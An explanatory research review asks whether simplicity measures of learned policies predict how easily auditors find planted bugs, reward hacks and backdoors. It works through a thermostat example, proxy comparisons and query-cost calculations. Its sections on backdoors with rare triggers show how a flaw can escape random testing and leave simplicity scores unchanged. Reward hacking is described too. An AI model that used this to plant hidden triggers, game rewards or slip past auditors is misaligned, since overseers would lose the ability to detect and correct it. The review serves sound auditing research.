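# Do simplicity measures of learned policies predict how easily auditors find hidden flaws?

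## What does it mean for simplicity to predict auditing?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A model that turns a patient's record into a risk estimate is a policy in a looser sense, and people audit it for much the same faults.

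An auditor is a person, program or AI model that examines a policy for flaws. Tests with auditors are slow and expensive, so researchers often compute a number from the policy's written form instead, such as the length of a program, the depth of a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) or a count of rules. They then treat a low number as a sign that people could check the policy. Researchers seldom test whether such a simplicity proxy deserves that trust. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 128 of the 18,254 papers in its search included any evaluation with people. That count covers all of explainable AI, and small readable policies are only a small part of the field, but it gives an idea of how often researchers assume explainability without testing it with people.

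### A thermostat and three ways to spoil it

Suppose a heating controller has learned three rules, which it checks in order:

1. If the room is below 16 °C, heat.
2. If someone is home and the room is below 20 °C, heat.
3. Otherwise, do not heat.

A planted flaw is a defect that a researcher puts into a policy on purpose, so that the right answer to the audit is known. The most basic kind is a bug, such as changing the 16 in the first rule to 6. With this change, the house still feels comfortable to anyone in it, but it gets dangerously cold when the family goes away. The policy still has three rules, so counting rules doesn't reveal the change.

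A reward hack is behaviour that scores well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted, satisfying the task "as defined but not the task as intended" (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Suppose the designers want to save energy, so they penalise the power the heater draws at the start of each hour, when the meter reports. Training could then add a rule at the top of the thermostat's list that keeps the heater off for the first minute of every hour, which would improve the score without lowering the bill. Someone reading the rules would notice this one at once, but might take it for a harmless quirk because the rules don't mention the meter. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan a similar fault for a simulated data centre, where the cooling controller swings its settings back and forth to keep momentary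 energy use low while breaking the temperature limits that apply over longer periods.

A backdoor is a planted flaw that acts only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. Here, a backdoor could be a rule that turns the heating on whenever the humidity sensor reads exactly 41.7%, whatever the temperature. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives the general form. On an ordinary input *x*, the backdoored policy *b* acts much like the clean policy *c*, so *b*(*x*) ≈ *c*(*x*). When the trigger is added to *x*, giving *t*(*x*), the backdoored policy approximates the behaviour *m* that the attacker wants, so *b*(*t*(*x*)) ≈ *m*(*t*(*x*)). A trigger can be a small patch of pixels in one frame, or a sequence of actions spread over several steps. The entry for *backdoor pattern* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a white square that makes an image classifier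 output a label the attacker chose.

How hard the humidity rule is to find depends on the auditor's access. A white-box auditor can read the policy's code, rules or weights as well as query it, and would see the backdoor as one of four lines. A black-box auditor can only query the policy. If they try random humidity readings to one decimal place, each query has about one chance in a thousand of hitting the trigger. They also never see how many rules there are, so the rule count can matter to them only to the extent that shorter policies behave more simply.

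### Tracing one decision, reading the whole policy

Simulatability is how well someone can work out a policy's output for a given input. The idea comes from Lipton (2016), who asked in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* whether a person given the input and the model's parameters could step through every calculation behind a prediction "in reasonable time". He noticed that tracing one decision can take much less work than understanding the whole model. A decision tree, for example, can have a great many nodes while each decision passes through only a few of them.

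The gap is large even for modest trees. A full binary tree of depth ten contains 1,023 tests, but any single decision uses only ten. An auditor can explain why the heating came on last night by reading those ten, but ruling out a backdoor by reading requires all 1,023, since the trigger could be on any branch. A proxy based on path length might therefore work well for audits of single decisions and badly for backdoor searches. Lipton also doubted that any class of model is inherently simulatable. He thought that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

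In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used a separate proxy for each kind of work: the time a computer needs to produce one action, and the size of the policy in bytes. Trees were simpler than small networks by one proxy but not by the other. No one read the policies in that evaluation, but the measures reproduced some conclusions of earlier user studies.

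Studies with people usually test forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A participant gets an explanation and an input and has to reproduce the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), which used multiple-choice questions, notes that no standard protocol exists. In a recent example, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning looked at situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man alongside a decision tree and inferred which action the tree would choose. The experimenters recorded accuracy, response time and trust. Participants were not looking for flaws and saw no larger or smaller tree for comparison, so the experiment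 measures simulation but not how simplicity affects it.

### What an audit can be scored on

The obvious score is the detection rate, the share of planted flaws, or of audit runs, in which the auditor identifies the flaw. Scoring requires a rule for what "identifies" means. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict how stroke patients will fare, mixed in 8 clean models, and had an AI model audit all of them blind, three times each. They fixed the rule before the first run and had a program apply it. If the flaw was an implausible jump in risk at some age or blood pressure, the auditor had to name the right input and direction, and place the jump to within a tenth of the input's range. It also matters whether flaws or runs are counted. The three runs on each flawed model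 always agreed about the planted flaw, so the 72 runs on flawed models carried about as much information as 24.

Time to detection and the number of queries measure how much effort an audit takes. If auditors always find the flaw in two policies, but need five minutes for one and five hours for the other, the detection rates are the same even though one policy is much easier to audit. Yet few studies report time. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that drove an output, and found that 77.9% measured how accurately people did the task but only 14.7% measured how long they took. Most of these studies were not audits, but audit research that also left out time would miss a good part of the benefit simplicity might plausibly have. Studies may leave out time partly because it is an awkward measure. *Objective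 Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists it as easy to record but "very noisy".

A false alarm is a reported flaw that the policy does not have. An auditor who reports everything has a perfect detection rate, so an audit experiment needs clean policies among the flawed ones to measure false alarms. Liu and Yang's auditor, for example, listed more problems on the clean models than on the flawed ones. Auditors' confidence is also worth measuring, but it is useful only if they are surer when they are right. Liu and Yang asked for a probability with each unexpected medical relationship that the auditor read out of a model, but not with each reported flaw. Confidence deserves more attention than it gets in simplicity research, because a tidy-looking policy could make auditors more confident without making them better at finding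 its flaws.

Rachum and colleagues propose measuring repair instead of judging whether the auditor named the right cause. Their score is the share of lost performance that the repair recovers, (repaired − broken) / (clean − broken). This avoids a subjective judgement by the experimenter, but it mixes the skill of finding a fault with the skill of fixing it.

### From a low score to a found flaw

Anyone who uses a simplicity proxy as evidence that a policy is easy to audit assumes that people simulate a policy better when its proxy score is low, and that people who simulate it better find more of its flaws or find them sooner.

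Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy of evaluations corresponds to this chain. Its three levels are a formal proxy with no humans, humans doing simplified tasks such as forward simulation, and humans doing the real task, for which they give identifying errors as an example. They think a proxy alone is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model, and they list which proxies suit which applications as an open problem. Nine years later, using a proxy alone is still common. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) measures simulatability "without human studies", by path length and rule count, for a game-playing system in which a few readable rules choose among neural-network skills. The score covers only the rules, so a backdoor inside one of the skills would not change it.

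The first link can fail because a policy's length doesn't determine how easy it is to follow. A one-line formula that multiplies six sensor readings is very hard to work out by hand. A deep tree can be easy to follow if most of its tests don't affect the outcome.

The second link fails in the thermostat's reward hack. A person can predict that policy perfectly, minute by minute, and see nothing wrong. An auditor can learn what the policy does by simulating it, but also needs some idea of what it should do. Evidence from outside auditing points to a similar gap. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) compared a task in which people predicted an AI's output with one in which they made the decision themselves with the AI's advice, and found that results on the first can be a misleading guide to results on the second.

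A program that audits a policy by running thousands of queries can find a fault without simulating the policy in Lipton's sense, so we can infer little about such an auditor from a result about human simulation.

### The study that would settle it

In a direct test, an experimenter would take several policies that do the same task equally well but differ in their proxy scores, put the same flaw into only some of them, and give them all to auditors who do not know which ones are flawed. The experimenter would record every outcome above, separately for black-box and white-box access.

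Each of those conditions is hard to meet. Smaller policies often perform worse, and their natural mistakes then distract the auditor from the planted flaw. Holding the flaw fixed is even harder. Liu and Yang add it to the model's output, *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *δ*(*x*), where *f* is the clean model and *δ* the flaw. This works for any kind of model as long as the auditor can only send queries, but an auditor with white-box access would see *δ* as a separate piece. The experimenter therefore has to write the flaw into the policy's own rules, which changes the proxy. The humidity backdoor, for example, adds one rule, which makes a list of three rules a third longer but a list of 300 rules only a third of one percent longer.

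Rachum and colleagues hold their set of faults fixed, but they vary the explanation method, not the simplicity of the policy, and their paper is a plan without results. Two of their controls would work well in a study of simplicity. One auditor gets no explanation, which shows how well an auditor can do with debugging skill alone, and another gets a description of the fault, which gives a rough upper limit on performance. Rachum and colleagues also concede that success on hand-made faults may not extend to the bugs of deployed systems, and a study of simplicity would have the same limitation.

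### Why a correlation can mislead

Most of the relevant studies report a correlation, often Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings agree. With *n* policies and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a policy's two ranks. The result is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

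This example has eight policies, four trees and four neural networks, and every network is larger than every tree. The numbers are invented and show how many minutes an auditor takes to find the same bug in each policy.

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Networks | 24 | 28 | 22 | 26 |

The rank correlation between size and time is 0.76 across all eight policies, but 0 within the trees and within the networks. The whole correlation comes from the difference between trees and networks, which differ in much besides size. It is therefore not strong support for using size as a proxy, and it would not help someone choose between two trees.

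We also can't infer the correlation between simplicity and flaw-finding by multiplying the correlations along the chain. If simplicity correlates at 0.6 with simulation, and simulation at 0.6 with flaw-finding, the correlation between simplicity and flaw-finding can still be as low as −0.28. Two equal correlations would each have to exceed about 0.71 to guarantee on their own that simplicity correlates positively with flaw-finding.

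Even a comparison within one class can mislead if the proxy misses what makes a policy hard to audit. *Pando* (2026) tested AI auditors on language models trained to follow hidden decision trees when recommending whether to buy a car, and found that the auditors did worse on deeper trees. But depth is a loose measure of difficulty. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show two of the *Pando* trees, both of depth three. One reduces to a single test, whether the car is used, because its other branches lead to the same answers, while the other depends on brand, seats and price. They say the two trees differ in effective complexity, meaning how complicated the function is rather than how large the rule looks when written down. Differences in effective complexity can also produce misleading correlations. Among these models, the more generally capable ones seemed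 easier to audit, even for an auditor that saw only ten correct input-output pairs and so could not have benefited from the model's abilities. That correlation almost disappeared once Wang and colleagues controlled for effective complexity.

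## How is the simplicity of a policy measured?

Proxies for simplicity often rank the same two policies in opposite orders, and most give a policy a different score if someone rewrites it without changing what it does.

### What the proxies count

Program length is the most general proxy, because people can write any policy as a program. It can be measured in characters or bytes, which give nearly the same count for most code. Both counts go up when a programmer chooses longer names. Counting the nodes of the program's syntax tree avoids this. A syntax tree breaks code into its grammatical parts, with one node for each statement, operator, variable and constant, so `temp < 16` and `room_temperature < 16` both have three nodes.

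Leaf count, depth and average decision path length are proxies for the simplicity of a decision tree. Suppose a tree has *L* leaves, the end points that hold its answers, and reaching leaf *i* takes *d*ᵢ tests. The tree's depth is the largest *d*ᵢ. Its average decision path length is Σ*p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of decisions that end at leaf *i*. The leaf count shows how much there is to read, since a tree of yes-or-no tests with *L* leaves has *L* − 1 tests. Depth is a much poorer guide, because a tree of depth ten can have from 11 to 1,024 leaves.

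For a set of rules *R*, researchers usually report the number of rules, |*R*|, and the total number of literals, Σ|*r*|, where |*r*| is the number of conditions in rule *r*. "If someone is home and the room is below 20 °C, heat" has two literals. Average path length can also be used for a rule list if *d*ᵢ is the number of conditions someone checks before finding that rule *i* applies.

Recent papers use different measures of simplicity. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves in the tree. One of its examples is a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart. Pruning cuts this tree from eight leaves to six without reducing its performance. The paper treats the smaller tree as more interpretable but states that only controlled user studies could confirm this.

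Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used Halstead effort, a software-engineering estimate of how long a program takes to understand and write. They had an AI system write programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors, then picked out the simplest program whose predictions were almost as good as the best. To compute Halstead effort, count the different operators (*n*₁) and the different variables and constants (*n*₂) in the code, and how often each kind appears in total (*N*₁ and *N*₂). Then

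effort = (*n*₁/2) × (*N*₂/*n*₂) × (*N*₁ + *N*₂) × log₂(*n*₁ + *n*₂).

Software engineers also use cyclomatic complexity, which depends on the number of branches, and cognitive complexity, which adds a penalty for nesting.

### Three ways to write one thermostat

The thermostat from the previous section heats below 16 °C, or below 20 °C if someone is home. Here it is in Python as a tree, a rule list and a one-line program. `True` means heat, and Python treats `home` as 1 when someone is home and 0 otherwise.

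```
# Tree
if home:
    if temp < 20: return True
    else: return False
else:
    if temp < 16: return True
    else: return False

# Rule list
if temp < 16: return True
if home and temp < 20: return True
return False

# One-line program
return temp < 16 + 4 * home
```

All three give the same answer for every input. In the table below, an operation is a test or an arithmetic step, and the averages treat every path through the code as equally common. To count rules for the tree, I turn each leaf into a rule whose conditions are the tests on the path to it.

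| | Tree | Rule list | One-line program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, without spaces | 84 | 58 | 20 |
| Syntax-tree nodes | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| Halstead effort | 128 | 142 | 48 |
| Rules, including the default | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total literals | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Most operations in one decision | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average operations per decision | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |

The one-line program is the simplest policy by length, and the tree is the most complicated. Ranking them by average operations per decision reverses this order. Halstead effort gives a third order, in which the rule list is the most complicated because the tree reuses the same few symbols.

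The averages also depend on how people use the thermostat. If the room is below 16 °C for 60% of decisions, the rule list needs at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 operations on average, fewer than the tree needs. The tree's depth also depends on the order of its tests. A tree that tested for 16 °C first would make the same decisions with a depth of three rather than two, which is why some researchers try to measure effective complexity instead.

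Rewriting a policy can also change what a bug does. Changing the 16 to a 6 in the rule list affects the house only when it is empty. In the one-line program, the same change also lowers the threshold for an occupied house from 20 °C to 10 °C, so the people living there would soon notice. An experimenter who made the same edit in both versions would plant two different flaws.

### Why length depends on the language

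The one-line program is so short partly because Python can multiply a number by a true-or-false value. The programmer would have to write out the condition in a language without this feature, but could write the whole policy as one word if the language had a built-in `thermostat` command.

Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to define length in a way that doesn't depend on such choices. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced it independently in the 1960s. The complexity of a string *x* in a language *A* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

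*K*_A(*x*) = min{|*p*| : *A*(*p*) = *x*}.

If a policy has finitely many possible observations, *x* can be a list of the action it takes for each one. All three versions of the thermostat produce the same list, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity, regardless of how long each version looks.

The definition still mentions a language, but the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof. Number all the possible languages, and build a universal language *U* whose programs start with *e* zeros and a one, followed by a program *p* in language number *e*. *U* then runs *p* in that language. Any program in language *A*, with number *e*, therefore works in *U* at a cost of *e* + 1 extra bits:

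*K*_U(*x*) ≤ *K*_A(*x*) + *e* + 1.

Translating from one universal language to another adds the same length to a program for every string *x*, so the complexities of *x* in the two languages differ by at most a constant *c*, which is roughly the length of the translation program.

For a long string, this constant hardly matters. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's guess that description lengths in reasonable languages would differ by at most "hundreds of bits", which is tiny compared with the text of *War and Peace*. But the one-line thermostat is only 20 characters long, or 160 bits at eight bits per character, so the constant could easily be larger than the whole policy.

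Switching languages can also change which of two policies counts as simpler. It can add up to *c* bits to one policy's complexity and take up to *c* bits off the other's, so the theorem guarantees the same order only if the two complexities differ by more than 2*c*. With a constant of 200 bits, the difference would have to exceed 400 bits, or 50 characters of code. Many of the small policies that researchers compare differ by less than that.

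The constant in the theorem can also be arbitrarily large, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a simple way to exploit this by changing an existing language so that one very short program stands for a long program of your choice. Every string therefore has some machine on which its complexity is minimal, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out.

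Another obstacle is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Researchers can measure only the programs they have, and the length of each is an upper bound on the length of the shortest equivalent program. A long policy may be complicated, or it may be a simple policy that the training algorithm encoded inefficiently.

These problems come up in practice because researchers often design a language for a single task. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, designed one for choosing which job each machine in a factory should do next. One of their learned policies uses two tests to choose between three standard scheduling rules, such as doing the shortest job first. To keep policies readable, they limit the depth to four.

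But each test is a formula with six weights, such as "1.00 + 0.79 × (machine load balance) − 0.84 × (share of machines available) + … > 0", and further code computes each quantity in it. A program with four levels of tests can contain 15 such formulas, with 90 weights in total, and still be within the limit. Unlike depth, Hu and colleagues' formula for running time includes the number of quantities in each test and the time the scheduling rule takes.

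### Unfolding policies into plain code

Kohler and colleagues tried to make comparisons fairer by translating every policy into the same plain language before measuring it. They first distilled neural networks from a public collection, meaning that they trained small policies to imitate the larger ones. The small policies were of four kinds: linear policies, which compare weighted sums of the inputs; ordinary decision trees; oblique trees, which use a weighted sum in each test; and small neural networks.

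In the main method, the small policy acts in the environment, the original network labels each state with the action it would take, and the small policy trains on those labels. These steps repeat several times. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, this method worked better than training only on states that the original network had visited. Kohler and colleagues think this is because the small policy learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. They produced about 40,000 policies, with roughly 35,000 for the control tasks, 5,000 for the robots and 400 for Atari games.

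They then "unfolded" the policies. Normally, a program that uses a trained policy calls a single command, such as `predict`, and a software library does the arithmetic internally. Unfolding replaces that command with ordinary Python code that lists every operation, and the computer carries out the operations one at a time. A linear policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, becomes three formulas with two inputs each, followed by a few lines that pick the action with the highest score.

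Policies of the same class but with very different numbers of parameters got almost the same scores without unfolding and different scores with it. The length of the unfolded code still depends on the language it is written in, and neural networks would look much shorter in a language with built-in matrix operations. Policies with loops are also hard to measure this way, since their unfolded length can change from one step to the next.

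Simplicity was measured by running time, a proxy for how hard it is to follow one decision, and by size in bytes, a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy. Unfolded trees ran faster than neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

Kohler and colleagues validated both measures against earlier user studies, without new participants. Those studies concluded that trees of different sizes differ in how interpretable people find them. The unfolded scores match this finding and the original scores don't, which is good evidence for unfolding. The studies also concluded that people understand trees more easily than models made of equations, but only the time measure matches that finding. Kohler and colleagues explain the size result by citing Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep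 tree. But since one measure supports each view, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the method.

Later papers can make this validation look stronger than it was. For example, *ReShap* (2026) has people work out which action a policy would take in an Atari game. It credits this protocol to Kohler and colleagues, but their own evaluation involved no people.

Running time is also a questionable measure of human effort. A processor multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them, while most people can see at once that 18 is less than 20 but would need a calculator for 30.830 × 0.047. Unfolding shows the reader each operation, but some operations are still harder to follow than others.

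The scores also depend heavily on the task. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores from features of each task, the number of inputs had 81% of the total importance for running time and 36% for size. A low score may therefore mean only that the task has few inputs, so it is safer to compare policies for the same task. No class of policy had the best trade-off between performance and simplicity on every task. A small network was best in a moon-landing task, and a tree was best in the game Pong.

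One of their checks comes close to auditing. They gave a solver, a program that can prove statements about other programs, random questions about whether the small neural networks would pick an action in a given range for at least one state in another given range. When the answer was no, the solver took longer on networks that the proxies rated as more complicated. This links the proxies to the time an automated check takes, but only for neural networks, and without planted flaws for the solver to find.

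### Asking a language model to explain the program

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, measured something closer to understanding. For their LINT score, one language model reads a program and describes it in everyday language. Another model, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the program. The score is the similarity between the behaviour of the original and that of the rebuilt version, averaged over *n* programs:

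LINT = (1/*n*) Σ *B*(*π*, rebuild(explain(*π*))),

where *B* runs from 0 for completely different behaviour to 1 for identical behaviour. (Kohler and colleagues describe LINT as a measure of the language model's perplexity, or how surprising it finds the text, but the score doesn't use perplexity.)

Bashir and colleagues told the first model not to describe the code line by line, which would be the obvious way to cheat, and not to use programming jargon. A third model checked for jargon. The researchers generated five rebuilt programs from each description and kept the best. All the models were GPT-4.

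The first test of the score used ten standard tasks in the language C, such as computing factorials and sorting. Each task had a readable program and an obfuscated one, meaning one deliberately made hard to read. The system rebuilt all ten readable programs and none of the obfuscated ones, which were winning entries in a contest for unreadable code. In one pair, the readable program has 13 lines and the obfuscated one has a single line, so a line count would have wrongly rated the obfuscated program as simpler.

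The second test used policies for a strategy game, 20 written by a search algorithm and 10 by people. Bashir and colleagues obfuscated them by adding lines that had no effect. This table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original.

| | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an algorithm | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

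The scores fell as expected, but the useless lines also made the programs longer, so counting lines would have given the same ranking. The size of the fall is more informative. For the algorithm's policies, a different policy picked at random from the same set matched the original's actions 73.3% of the time, so with the larger number of useless lines, the description helped no more in matching actions than a random pick.

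No people took part in this evaluation either. Bashir and colleagues assumed that obfuscated code is less interpretable. That is reasonable for contest entries, but the evaluation doesn't show that LINT can rank two ordinary policies correctly. They also warn that a language model may know more, or less, than the people who will read the policy. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, and a newer one might well rebuild the obfuscated programs too, which would raise their scores even though they were just as hard for people to read.

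LINT's biggest weakness for auditing is that it compares behaviour in ordinary situations. If a policy has a backdoor that acts in one state out of a thousand and the description leaves it out, the rebuilt policy could still match the original 99.9% of the time. A high LINT score would show that someone can convey the policy's usual behaviour in words, but it would give little reassurance about a flaw that rarely appears.

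### What a simplicity score leaves out

Recent papers still mostly use simple counts. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* applies them to its system, NEXUS, on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine fights enemies, rescues divers and comes up for air. NEXUS combines readable rules with a neural-network skill for each of these tasks. The paper compares it with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose the submarine's individual moves.

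| | Rules | Literals | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules narrow down the skills | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The difference in checks comes partly from how the paper counts them. For NUDGE, the paper assumes a reader goes through the rules in order and checks every condition of each rule, even after one condition has turned out to be false. This gives 377 checks over the 16 possible outcomes, an average of 23.56. For NEXUS, the count stops as soon as the answer is clear.

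If the reader could also stop early with NUDGE, and the first condition of every failed rule was false, the average would be only (120 + 46)/16, or about 10.4 checks. NUDGE therefore needs between 3.5 and 8 times as many checks as the four-rule version of NEXUS. The difference is large even at the low end, but the high end depends on counting checks differently for the two systems.

The averages also treat every outcome as equally common. For the four-rule version, this assumes a quarter of decisions are to surface, which takes only one check. But in games played by the two-rule version, the submarine was trying to surface in about 7% of steps. If the four-rule version plays similarly, its real average is higher than three.

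More seriously, the counts cover different amounts of each system. NUDGE's 16 rules go down to the submarine's moves, whereas the counts for NEXUS leave out neural networks with thousands of weights each. The paper acknowledges this and leaves a user study for future work. Its numbers support the claim that people can easily follow why NEXUS picks a skill, but don't show that NEXUS as a whole is simpler than NUDGE.

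A proxy can even rate the less interpretable of two policies as simpler, as happens with the two versions of NEXUS. In the two-rule version, the rules only exclude some of the skills, and a neural network chooses among the rest. The paper describes that choice as only partially interpretable and recommends the four-rule version to anyone who puts interpretability first. Yet all three proxies rate the two-rule version as simpler, because it has fewer rules, fewer literals and fewer checks per decision.

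## Why might a simpler policy be easier to audit?

An auditor can look for a flaw by reading a policy or by running it. The usual argument for simplicity is that a shorter policy takes less time to read. But the time it takes to find a flaw by running the policy depends on how often the flaw affects the policy's behaviour, and even a short policy can have a flaw that almost never does. Nearly all the evidence on this point is mathematical and concerns automated auditors or idealised readers. It relates the form of a policy directly to finding flaws, without testing whether anyone can simulate the policy.

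### Reading cost and testing cost

Suppose a policy has *N* rules and an auditor takes *r* seconds to compare each one with what the policy should do. Then

reading cost = *r* × *N*.

This assumes that every rule takes equally long to check and that the auditor recognises a wrong rule on sight. Both assumptions favour simpler policies, since halving the number of rules then halves the work.

Now suppose the auditor sends random inputs instead, takes *q* seconds over each, and can tell whether the output is wrong. If the flaw acts on a share *p* of inputs, the first wrong output appears after 1/*p* queries on average, so

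testing cost = *q* / *p*.

Software testers call *p*, the chance that a random query triggers a failure, the failure rate. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) notes that this rate is fixed before testing starts but unknown to the tester. The chance that *n* random queries all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 99% chance of at least one hit takes about ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*) queries. The number of rules in the policy does not appear in this formula. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives 458 runs for a bug that appears 1% of the time and 13 runs for one that appears 30% of the time. An auditor who sees no failure in 10,000 random queries can rule out, with 95% confidence, only flaws that affect more than about three inputs in 10,000.

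### Two flaws in a tree with 16 leaves

A complete decision tree of depth four has 16 leaves. If its input features are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, each leaf receives one input in 16.

The first flaw flips the output of one leaf. For the second, the attacker replaces one leaf with a chain of ten further tests, each on an input that the path has not used yet. Failing any test leads to a leaf with the original output. Only an input that passes all ten gets the wrong output, so this flaw is a backdoor with a trigger of 14 input values.

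| | Clean tree | One leaf flipped | Chain of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 16 | 16 | 26 |
| Maximum depth | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Average path length | 4 | 4 | about 4.125 |
| Share of inputs affected | none | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16,384 |
| Random queries to the first hit, on average | | 16 | 16,384 |
| Random queries for a 99% chance of a hit | | 72 | about 75,450 |

The average path barely grows because only one input in 16 enters the chain, and those inputs go through just under two more tests on average.

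Suppose an auditor takes 30 seconds to check a leaf and one second to run a query. Reading the whole tree takes 8 minutes with the flipped leaf and 13 minutes with the backdoor. Random testing finds the flipped leaf in 16 seconds on average, but takes more than four and a half hours to find the backdoor. The auditor should therefore test for the flipped leaf and read for the backdoor, but cannot determine from any simplicity score which flaw the tree has.

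The three proxies measure only the policy, but a flaw is a difference between the policy and what its designers wanted, so a flaw can appear or disappear without changing them. The flipped leaf is a real flaw that changes none of the proxies. Maximum depth looks like the best warning sign for the chain because it jumps from 4 to 14, but changing the chain's last leaf back to the correct output removes the flaw and leaves all three proxies the same.

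A depth limit does guarantee, though, that if two trees of depth at most *d* over yes-or-no inputs differ at all, they differ on at least 1/2ᵈ of the possible inputs. A tree of depth *d* can be written as a polynomial of degree at most *d* in its inputs, so the difference between two such trees is also a polynomial of degree at most *d*. Any such polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least 1/2ᵈ of the inputs. If an auditor knows that both the intended policy and the audited one have depth four or less, 72 random queries are enough for a 99% chance of exposing any flaw.

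This is a good argument for simplicity even when the auditor can't read the policy, but it works only if the inputs are split evenly. The thermostat's humidity backdoor adds only one test, yet it acts on about one reading in a thousand because the sensor can show a thousand values.

### Choosing queries instead of guessing

White-box access lets an auditor test a policy with far fewer queries. An auditor who can see the tree with the chain can write one input for each leaf and cover the whole policy in 26 queries, while random testing needs 16,384 on average. The number of queries then depends on the number of leaves, so a simplicity proxy becomes useful for testing as well as for reading.

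*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves versions of both models of auditing effort. The auditor checks whether changing a single feature, such as a loan applicant's sex, ever changes a model's output. Suppose a share *ε* of input pairs would reveal this, and the auditor accepts a probability *δ* of missing it. Random testing then needs on the order of (1/*ε*) × ln(1/*δ*) pairs, whatever the kind or size of the model. If the model is a decision tree that returns the path behind each answer, the auditor can choose inputs that reach unseen branches, and needs at most on the order of *V* queries, where *V* is the number of nodes in the tree.

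They also trained trees of different depths on three datasets and ran each audit 1,000 times. The last two columns give the average number of queries.

| Dataset | Depth | Nodes | Random testing | With decision paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 9 | 188 | 248 | 11 |
| | 12 | 552 | 299 | 9 |
| | 15 | 1,158 | 160 | 10 |
| Forest cover | 7 | 119 | 17 | 2 |
| | 15 | 4,196 | 9 | 2 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 176 | 17 |
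| | 12 | 629 | 276 | 36 |
| | 15 | 1,030 | 905 | 54 |

The larger forest-cover tree has 35 times as many nodes as the smaller one but took about half as many random queries. As tree size increased, the number of random queries rose fivefold on the credit data, and rose and then fell on the income data. Size was therefore a poor predictor of how many random queries were needed. With decision paths, the number of queries grew with size only on the credit data, and it was always far below the number of nodes.

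The experiment varies simplicity and measures an auditor's effort, which few studies do, but it doesn't hold the flaw fixed, because each tree learned its own dependence on the feature during training. The path-based auditor also stops as soon as the feature appears on a path. If the tree tests the feature but gives the same answer either way, this auditor would raise a false alarm, while random testing would keep looking for a real change in output. The last two columns therefore measure slightly different things.

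An auditor can't list a neural network's leaves, as with a decision tree, but looking inside the network can still help. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two methods on small language models, and both gave better estimates than random sampling. One searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal activity. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that works from a network's weights without running any inputs. It beats sampling on wide networks with random weights, although trained networks may be harder. These methods estimate how often something happens, but an auditor often needs to find only one failure, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns is a different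 task.

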